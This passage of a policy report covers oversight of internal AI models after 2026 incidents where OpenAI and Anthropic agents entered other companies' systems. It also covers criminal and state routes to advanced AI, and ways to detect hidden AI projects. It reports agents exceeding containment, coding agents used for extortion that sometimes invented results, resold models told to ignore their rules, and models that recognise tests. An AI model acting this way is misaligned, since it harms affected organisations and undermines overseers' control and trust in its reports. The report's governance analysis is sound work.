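The dispute over the 2026 incidents centres on that provision. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers the companies' tests. OpenAI's prototype supports their argument, because the company was only testing it and never meant to sell it. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did end up in real companies' systems. OpenAI could reply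 that it had planned a laboratory test, and that an accident did not change what kind of test it was. That is a plausible reading of the act's wording but a poor result for a safety law, since it would excuse a developer because its containment had failed.

The European Commission may soon have to take a position. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate both, possibly before the end of the month. Since August 2026 it has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Even if it wins the argument about the law's scope, it will know less about internal models than about products. Kwon and Casper explain that developers must give it a detailed report when they put a model on the market, but for a purely internal model it mainly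 sees a general description of the company's safety procedures.

### Washington's voluntary framework

The US government has seen some models before release through a separate arrangement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement.

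On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules that restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the government cited cybersecurity, and that after reaching an agreement Anthropic added a safeguard that would also reject some harmless requests. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's description of the system as licensing in practice seems right, because a company may not feel free to decline such a request after seeing a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks.

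Developers did not know what the government required of them. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that he supported clear regulation but that it was hard to build "when there's a moving target". The rules were still not public in November, when The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not release information about the framework.

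There is a reasonable argument for keeping some of it secret. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned in the same Axios article that laboratories might try to game any benchmarks the government used. Detailed test questions about weapons could also help people build them. But the government could withhold the questions and still publish who makes the decision, which dangers they consider, how long they have and how a company can appeal. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because its developer was out of favour.

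The framework is about releases, so it does not have to cover a model that a company keeps for itself. It may even encourage companies to keep models internal, because a developer that expects a long and unpredictable review can avoid it by using its best model for research and selling a weaker one.

### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to its own employees' access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

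In November, OpenAI announced a similar programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements could do more about internal models than any of the state laws, because the assessors can see a model while the company is still using and changing it. Because METR works with both companies, it might also notice when one falls below the other's standards. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI had already asked METR and Redwood Research to assess its models' behaviour, and Anthropic was discussing a METR review that would cover every transcript.

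The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. An examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does. Kwon and Casper give the similar example of nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data. METR can publish a worrying report, but it can't order Anthropic to stop using a model, and it is there because Anthropic invited it. A company could also redact the most important finding, since a model's most dangerous ability may well be confidential. The best test of the arrangement will come when METR reports something the company would rather keep private.

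### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A full account of how an agent broke into a system could help someone repeat the attack, and details of a company's defences could help a thief steal its model weights. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript from its three incidents but held back the others to protect the organisations whose systems its models had entered. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, because revealing how they trained a model gives competitors the benefit of their research. According to the race model, publishing an AI system's abilities can also make a race more dangerous when the competitors are close. Staff may also write franker risk assessments if they don't expect them to be published.

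These are much stronger reasons to keep information from the public and competitors than from a regulator that can protect secrets, and the state laws already provide for confidentiality. New York restricts access to reports on internal use to authorised staff and exempts them from public records requests. When a developer redacts a document it must publish, it has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Security would be a stronger objection if officials were likely to leak or lose the reports. They could, but the risk grows with the amount of technical detail, and the law requires only summaries.

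Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, used the July attack to argue that no "single company working in secret" would solve AI safety. His company's business is sharing open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the events of July support it. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published what happened. As a result, three organisations received a warning they were entitled to, which would otherwise have come later or not at all. A confidential report to an office in California would have had that effect only if the office had passed the warning on.

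The disagreement will become more important if companies stop releasing their best models. Mills found that people at both Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, perhaps selling what the models produced in fields such as science and mathematics. That would keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but it would also leave customers, independent researchers and most officials unable to test the most capable models. The quarterly summary would then become one of the few things a government was legally entitled to receive.

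## Reported cases of criminals and states acquiring advanced AI

Disclosure laws reach only companies that acknowledge building frontier models. Criminals and foreign governments don't file disclosures, so outsiders learn about their AI from police assessments, indictments, trade records and developers' investigations. In nearly all documented cases, the criminals or governments obtained AI that a company had already built.

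### Four routes to advanced AI

A group that wants advanced AI can train a model, steal an existing model's weights, distil a rival's model, or use a publicly available model, either as a paid service or by downloading its weights. Stealing weights gives the group an exact copy of a model, which may be one that its developer never released. Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities to another model, which the group must already have. Neither theft nor distillation alone can put a group ahead of the developer it copies.

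| Route | What it takes | Known criminal cases | Known cases involving states or their companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars for the final run alone, and about 100,000 advanced chips for months | None | American and Chinese companies, openly |
| Stealing weights | A break-in or a corrupt insider, then a handful of chips | An image model in 2022 | None made public for a frontier model |
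| Distilling a rival's model | Thousands to millions of queries, plus a model and chips of one's own | None on a large scale | Six Chinese companies, according to American agencies |
| Using a public or open-weight model | A subscription or a good computer | Many | Many, including espionage |

### What criminals do with AI

Organised crime uses AI mainly to deceive people. Europol's *EU SOCTA 2025* (2025), the EU police agency's assessment of serious and organised crime, describes gangs that write scam messages in several languages, clone voices, fake live video and automate phishing. Criminals can do much of this without special technical skill. The assessment describes these methods but does not count cases. Europol also speculates that fully autonomous AI "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks", but gives no example of one.

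A year later, Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) reported that AI lets less skilled people start committing cybercrime and lets criminals run operations with less direct involvement. Fraud is now the fastest-growing area of organised crime. Some networks have bought their own servers, which are harder for police to find and seize. A gang could run an open-weight model on these servers, but training a frontier model takes far more hardware.

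Some criminals sell what they call their own AI. ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime* describes language models that people have built or adapted to work without ethical limits and sold for purposes such as writing malware. Building a model is very different from adapting one, and the best-known example, WormGPT, was an adaptation. It appeared on criminal forums in 2023 and reportedly ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined two later products sold under the same name. One sent its customers' requests to Grok, and the other ran on an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The sellers had supplied a name and instructions telling the model to ignore its rules.

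When a criminal uses an AI service, its developer can see more than the police because it holds the conversations. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes one criminal who used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used the same agent against about thirty organisations and got into a few. The agent did 80–90% of the work, though it sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but published little that would let outsiders check this.

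Developers can't see what people do with open weights on their own machines, so these reports miss the criminals who hide best. Harm to victims is a useful cross-check because it shows up whichever model the attacker used. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, points to data suggesting that cyber incidents stayed roughly flat, with no sudden wave, after the release of Claude Fable 5 in June. However, the data cover only a few months, and many victims never report an attack.

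In most of these cases, social media is used to find victims. According to ASIS International, the US Federal Trade Commission counted $2.1 billion in reported losses in 2025 from frauds that began on social media, and about 70% of those losses came from frauds that began on Facebook, WhatsApp or Instagram. These figures include frauds that did not involve AI.

### Could a gang pay for a frontier model?

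There is no public record of a criminal group training a frontier model or trying to. The cost, a common explanation, is only part of the reason.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours (hours of work by one Nvidia H100 chip) to train Grok 4. At about $2 an hour to rent a chip, that comes to $490 million. The estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI and could be far from the true figure. As of September 2026, Epoch AI listed this as the largest training run it knew of. A chart by Poleg in *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive known run at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. Developers have probably done larger runs since without publishing the details. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though much of that would have gone on serving customers.

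The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, data generation and unreleased models. If xAI divided its spending similarly, Grok 4 cost closer to $5 billion than $500 million to develop. Companies that follow the leaders spend far less. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on R&D compute over a year.

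Most criminal businesses could not afford even that. Europol gives the example of Archetyp Market, a drug market on the dark web with 600,000 users. Its customers traded at least €250 million over about five years, and the operators would have kept only a commission. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated that ransomware victims worldwide paid about $814 million in 2024. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025, so if victims paid a similar total that year, the average brand took in less than $7 million.

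*Inflection Point* (2025), a report by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), puts the combined profits of Southeast Asia's scam centres at just under $40 billion a year. Those profits are spread over hundreds of sites, many of them staffed by trafficking victims held captive. If there were 400 sites, the average would be about $100 million each, but some owners control many sites. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with running forced-labour scam compounds, and the government sought forfeiture of 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. Prince Group denies wrongdoing. If the allegations are true, one criminal organisation held enough to pay for Grok 4's final training run thirty times, or for the whole development of such a model about three times.

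Europol estimates that authorities in the EU confiscate only about 2% of criminal proceeds, so the few richest groups could pay for a frontier training run. Lack of money therefore doesn't explain why none of them is known to have tried.

Chips are one obstacle. Finishing a training run of 246 million H100-hours in 100 days takes about 102,500 linked chips and a site that draws about 130 megawatts on average. With 2,000 chips, a large order on the black market, the same run would take 14 years. According to American prosecutors, Chen's businesses included large bitcoin mines, so a criminal group may know how to run buildings that use a lot of power. But bitcoin-mining chips can do only one kind of calculation and can't train AI. A criminal group would also need specialists who can earn very high pay in legal jobs.

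Motive may matter more than any of this. A criminal gang that wants to run better scams can rent an excellent model for a few dollars, and would gain little from spending billions on a slightly better one. A group seeking political power might reason differently, and so might a state that steals money. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, enough to pay for three training runs the size of Grok 4's.

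### How quickly old abilities become cheap

Criminals do not need frontier AI if they can wait for the same capabilities to get cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

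The price of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new. At first it falls at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is about 5-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can charge a premium only until competitors catch up. A gang could therefore get most of the saving by waiting a short time.

Other researchers get different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier results from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies lose money, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall. Another argued that benchmarks leave out the retries, checks and human approval that real work needs, so the cost of a finished job must be falling more slowly. Both are good points about honest businesses,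 but they are weaker for fraudsters, who benefit from subsidized prices and can send many messages that fail for each one that works.

All of this is the cost of *running* a model that somebody else has trained. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training frontier models had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. Suppose that a gang pays $1 million today to use some AI ability, and that a frontier training run costs $500 million. If both trends hold for two years, the gang will pay about $6,000 for the same ability, while the frontier run will cost between $2 billion and $4.5 billion. Because training costs are rising, the falling price of using existing AI is no evidence that a small secret group is about to overtake the leading developers.

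Abilities also spread through open-weight models. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between open-weight and closed models briefly closed in 2024 but reopened in 2025. Even so, restricting a dangerous ability may delay its spread by only a year or so. If a one-year lag applies to hacking, then by spring 2027 home computers could run models that hack as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April 2026. But Epoch AI measured the lag on general tests and chatbot ratings, and it could be longer for a skill that developers deliberately leave out of open models.

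### Stealing the weights

A poor group could avoid the cost of developing an advanced model by stealing one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Holding it in memory takes 13 H100 chips, at 80 gigabytes each, so two standard eight-chip servers could run it. The servers would cost well under $1 million, compared with the billions the developer spent.

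RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the standard study of this danger, describes 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing staff to intercepting hardware before it arrives. It also defines five levels of security by who they should keep out. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 2 professional but opportunistic hackers, level 3 crime syndicates and disloyal insiders, level 4 routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations. The study concluded that developers could not yet reach level 5 and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

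Developers have since improved their defences, mostly against criminals. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter standard with more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in under three hours. At 1 megabyte a second it would take nearly 12 days, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic said the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers.

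No known theft has obtained a frontier model. In October 2022 hackers broke into NovelAI, a small start-up, and its image-generating model was soon circulating online. The weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing them with selected researchers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom American prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files he took describe Google's chips and the software that links them, which would help someone build a data centre, but they contain no model.

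Nobody has publicly shown that a state or a gang holds the stolen weights of a leading closed model. A theft could still have gone undetected, because copying weights leaves the originals in place and a thief who runs the model privately leaves little trace. The victim may not notice the break-in, as happened with two of the organisations that Claude models entered in 2026.

### The dispute over distillation

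Distillation, which copies a model by training another on its answers, is much better documented. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers noticed in 2024 that people apparently linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said that distillers had targeted them. Lawfare reports 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries. Anthropic attributed most of the exchanges, about 13 million, to MiniMax. It traced them through internet addresses, payment and account patterns and, in some cases, information from other companies.

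In April Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, took up the accusation in a memo, writing that foreign groups, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns. In July the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, but said it still supported open-weight models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios calling ordinary distillation vital to open innovation but "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" unacceptable.

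On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from US AI models since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also sets out which models each company targeted and how the company disguised its requests.

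China rejects the charge. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and Associated Press (2026) reported that China criticised the advisory the day after it came out. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had taken a different line in talks in July, defending distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build a competitor, and the officials' defence does not easily cover the use of fake accounts.

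The two governments also disagree about how much distillation matters. The advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several. Kratsios himself had argued in April that the copies lack the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

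If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 2,000 tokens, they totalled 32 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, over 400 times as many. Stolen answers on that scale cannot replace pre-training, so a distiller still needs its own data, chips and engineers. They could matter a great deal in post-training, where a small number of good examples can teach a model to reason or use tools. Distillation could therefore explain much of why a Chinese model behaves like Claude, but less of how its developer could train it.

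Company accounts give only weak support to the idea that copying saves money. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company which learns from the leaders can skip many experiments, so its final training runs should take a larger share of its compute spending. That share was 23% at MiniMax, compared with 10% at OpenAI, but it was only 12% at Z.ai, which the agencies also accuse of copying.

The advisory establishes less about the Chinese state. State "awareness" of the copying, which the advisory calls only "likely", would not show that the state directed it. The six companies sell or publish their models, so what they copied has mostly ended up in public products. Nobody has published evidence that the results go to a hidden government project, though such a project could download the open-weight models.

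### Smuggled chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies still want them because, according to Epoch AI, limits on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to produce enough of its own, and the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and badly documented.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI worked it out in two ways and blended the results:

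1. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to lawful buyers, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this for claims that may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling.
2. It multiplied the number of sellers in China, somewhere between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which could be as few as 200 or as many as 12,000.

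Both calculations are uncertain because two cases make up almost 90% of the missing chips, and no court has ruled on either. In one, prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company. The prosecutors state in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, and Epoch AI reads other passages as suggesting that at least half of the total did. The other case rests on reporting by Bloomberg. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China or elsewhere.

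The detection rate is also a guess, based on how often investigators catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% possible, and that range alone makes the estimate vary eightfold.

Similar estimates by other groups add limited support, partly because they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, with a claimed stock of roughly 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, but it started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS. Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia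 in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but these are unlikely to explain a gap of more than $3 billion.

Smuggling on this scale is real, though nobody knows its exact size. It is unclear whether the chips supply a secret project. If 660,000 H100s were in one place, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 16 days, but the evidence points to a scattered market. Sellers told reporters of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time, and the largest single orders they described were for a few thousand. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so buyers have no need to hide them from their own government. In most cases, the hardware has been traced only as far as a broker. A patient buyer could have assembled a large cluster from many small orders, but no published case shows this.

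Epoch AI notes that American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in data centres outside China, so a Chinese developer doesn't have to smuggle them.

### What governments have announced

The idea of a government project to build AGI comes mainly from Washington. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret during World War II, but the commission made its proposal in a public report and mostly suggested long contracts and priority supplies for private AI companies. The report included little evidence that China was also racing to AGI.

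A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI models and agents for research in fields such as nuclear energy, materials and biotechnology. It compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its stated aim is faster science, and it does not mention building superintelligence. The leading AI companies have signed up as partners.

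On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that the Washington Examiner reported would be led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The announcement is not evidence that the government is training a superintelligence. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that much of the group's work will be classified, but that would be equally true if it only monitored foreign AI.

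China's published plans put more weight on using AI than on reaching AGI first. A 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims to have AI agents and AI-equipped devices in use across more than 70% of the economy and society by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Some Chinese companies have stated more ambitious goals than the government has in these plans. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that the company was working towards superintelligence.

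China could have a secret programme alongside these public ones, and so could the United States, but the chips known to be in China would limit a Chinese one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A hidden Chinese project on the scale of the leading American ones would have to take chips from companies that are already short of them, or draw on a supply that prosecutors have not found and trade statistics do not show.

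## How a hidden AI project could be detected

A secret group that trained its own frontier model would need chips, buildings, electricity and skilled people, and any of these can reveal the project. Intelligence agencies can look for such signs on their own, and researchers have worked out how states could do so together under an agreement to limit AI development. No such agreement exists, and most of the methods are untried on AI, although inspectors have used several of them on nuclear and chemical weapons for decades.

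Arms-control experts call the checking of an agreement verification. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split it into four questions:

1. Do known data centres do the AI work that their owners report?
2. Does that work obey the rules?
3. Do the same data centres also do work that nobody reports?
4. Are there large data centres that nobody has reported at all?

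A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whatever inspectors were worst at checking, so an inspection system is only about as good as its weakest part. A hidden project could use spare computing time in a known data centre or run in an unknown one, and each case requires different detection methods.

### Following the chips

Inspectors could use chip sales records to work out how many AI chips are missing, by subtracting the number they can find from the number that factories have made. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying on this method more than on searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which probably contain no such chips. Inspectors would log each new chip at the factory and track it through every sale until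 they saw it destroyed.

Even a small error in the chip records would matter. Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If the records lost track of 1% of 2 million chips, the missing 20,000 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 17 months. Chips already sold are a bigger problem, because nobody has kept a central register of them and smugglers have moved many. Tracking only new chips would not solve this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in their draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that the danger depends on the absolute number of untracked chips, even if they become a small share of the total.

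Suppliers' invoices and delivery records can also help reveal a hidden project, since a data centre needs specialised equipment besides chips. Auditors can check whether an organisation's spending matches what it says it bought. Baker and his co-authors treat such documents as a supplement to other evidence because people can forge them. But forging records that match the books of several companies would require help from people at each one, and any of them might reveal the forgery.

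### What power and heat reveal

An H100 GPU uses 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 therefore draws about 130 megawatts, and a cluster of 10,000 draws about 13 megawatts.

The computing that new chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, so a project with newer chips needs less power for the same work. At that rate, chips equivalent to 10,000 H100s would need 8.1 megawatts after one year, 5.1 after two and 3.2 after three.

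Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. A large intelligence agency could examine that many one at a time, and a 13-megawatt site would be among them. After one year of efficiency gains, the same computing power would need less than 10 megawatts, putting the site in a much larger group that nobody has counted as well. A site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would take about five and a half years to drop below that threshold. There are surely more large data centres now than in 2023, so each stands out less.

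Better algorithms also reduce the power needed. Each year, training a model to a given level of ability takes roughly a third as many operations as the year before. Combined with more efficient chips, this cuts the power needed almost fivefold a year. A 130-megawatt project would need 27 megawatts a year later and less than 6 the year after. These figures apply to a group willing to reach today's level of ability late. Leading developers have increased the size of their training runs faster than chips have become more efficient, so a secret project that wanted to be first would have needed more power every year.

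Satellite images show a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment, substation and transmission lines. Infrared images show its heat, which is about 13 megawatts for a 13-megawatt site because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Neither kind of image shows what the computers are doing. Scher and Thiergart cite a figure that more than 80% of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI, so power and heat are mainly useful for choosing which sites to inspect.

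Scher and Thiergart doubt that a search for buildings would be enough, because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. In their example, 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each replace a single data centre with 100,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use.

Scher and his co-authors rated how useful each method would be to a government checking on another country. In the table, "strong" means they rated the method "very useful", and "partial" means the method helps but nobody should rely on it. The power figures assume 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

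| Method | 100,000 H100s (130 MW) | 10,000 (13 MW) | 1,000 (1.3 MW) | 100 (0.13 MW) | 16 (0.02 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Inspections | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Satellite and aerial images | Strong | Strong | Partial | None | None |
| Power monitoring | Strong | Strong | None | None | None |
| Informants and interviews | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
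| Whistleblowers | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

These ratings are informed guesses, and other estimates differ. Scher and Thiergart thought that looking for buildings might work if the aim were to find only sites with more than 50,000 chips, whereas the table puts the threshold nearer 10,000. Baker and his co-authors treat satellite images as a supplement for sites of any size, because a determined state could evade them. They also say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are.

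### Inside a data centre

Anyone who walks into a large data centre can tell what it is from the server racks and cooling equipment. Inspectors can then count chips, compare serial numbers with sales records, and check the building for rooms missing from its plans. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals can show whether anyone has moved the hardware.

Inspectors can test a site's declaration by checking a random sample of its chips. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips and 500 of them are missing. If inspectors check 60 at random, the chance that they find at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Random checks are therefore very good at testing a declaration, but they can't find an undeclared site.

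It is harder to tell what the chips are computing. Under one proposal, which works like an audit, the owner lists every large job, and inspectors rerun random pieces of those jobs on computers both sides trust and check whether the results match. They then compare the time the jobs took with the total available. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours available. If the verified jobs account for 6.5 million, at most 700,000 could have gone to something else. Over a year, those unexplained hours would add up to about 3% of Grok 4's training run.

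This kind of audit could catch a company using publicly known chips for secret work, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, but it is one of the methods furthest from being ready.

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Highly feasible, in less than a year |
| Inspections of declared sites | Technically possible now, if governments allow access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Ready, with precedents in other fields |
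| Sealed devices, added to existing chips, that report their location | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and fit |
| Secure location reporting built into new chips | At least two years away |
| Devices that record the data passing between chips, or their power use, to check reported work | Unsolved technical problems |

Scher and Thiergart estimated the times in the table in November 2024, and by their estimate the first secure chips could have been ready by now. But a year later, Scher and his co-authors knew of no significant progress and still expected the work to take two to five more years. Part of the difficulty, according to Baker and his co-authors, is that a security feature has to withstand attacks by the state that owns the chip and perhaps by the company that made it, when individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features in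 other products.

### People who know

Interviews and whistleblower programmes can both reveal a hidden project because it is hard to keep a large group quiet. Interviewers look for contradictions between accounts that should match, and whistleblowers come forward deliberately. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists probably leave out workers such as builders and maintenance staff.

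If each of 287 people independently has a 1% chance of revealing a project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 94%, but it falls to 25% if each person's chance is 0.1%. Group size therefore matters less than it seems if each member has good reason to stay silent. Most of the proposals try to make each person more likely to speak up.

The draft treaty would make confidentiality contracts unenforceable against whistleblowers, ban retaliation against them and their relatives, and offer whole families asylum and safe passage. It leaves out payment, because states may see payment as bribing citizens to betray their country. But there is a good precedent in the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

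Automation threatens detection through whistleblowers, because a project that replaces most of its researchers with AI has fewer people who could report it. Baker et al. suggest that states could require AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that behaviour, but that person would also know about the project and could report it.

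### Why research is harder to find than training

A ban on large training runs would still let developers improve their algorithms and so do more with fewer chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how states could check a ban on the research itself. Such a ban would be hard to check because about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than 8 H100s provide. Eight H100s draw about 10 kilowatts, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

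Inspectors could detect some hidden research when a group tests it at a larger scale. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group that wants to know whether its discovery matters has to test it on more chips, which are easier to find. Under the treaty, inspectors would already be watching most large clusters. Scher proposes that they review the code of training runs there for methods that nobody has published or approved. A new method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research, even if inspectors never found where.

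Scher lists 28 measures and judges two of the oldest, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, the most effective against covert projects. For organisations that declare themselves, Scher prefers software that reads their code, monitors what their AI models are working on, and refers a case to a human inspector only when it finds something suspicious. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the permitted methods cannot explain. The results would be weak evidence, because nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be, and some models now recognise tests.

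Scher guesses that making the research a crime would by itself cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, since most researchers want to keep their jobs and stay out of prison. The law would not deter anyone working secretly for a state.

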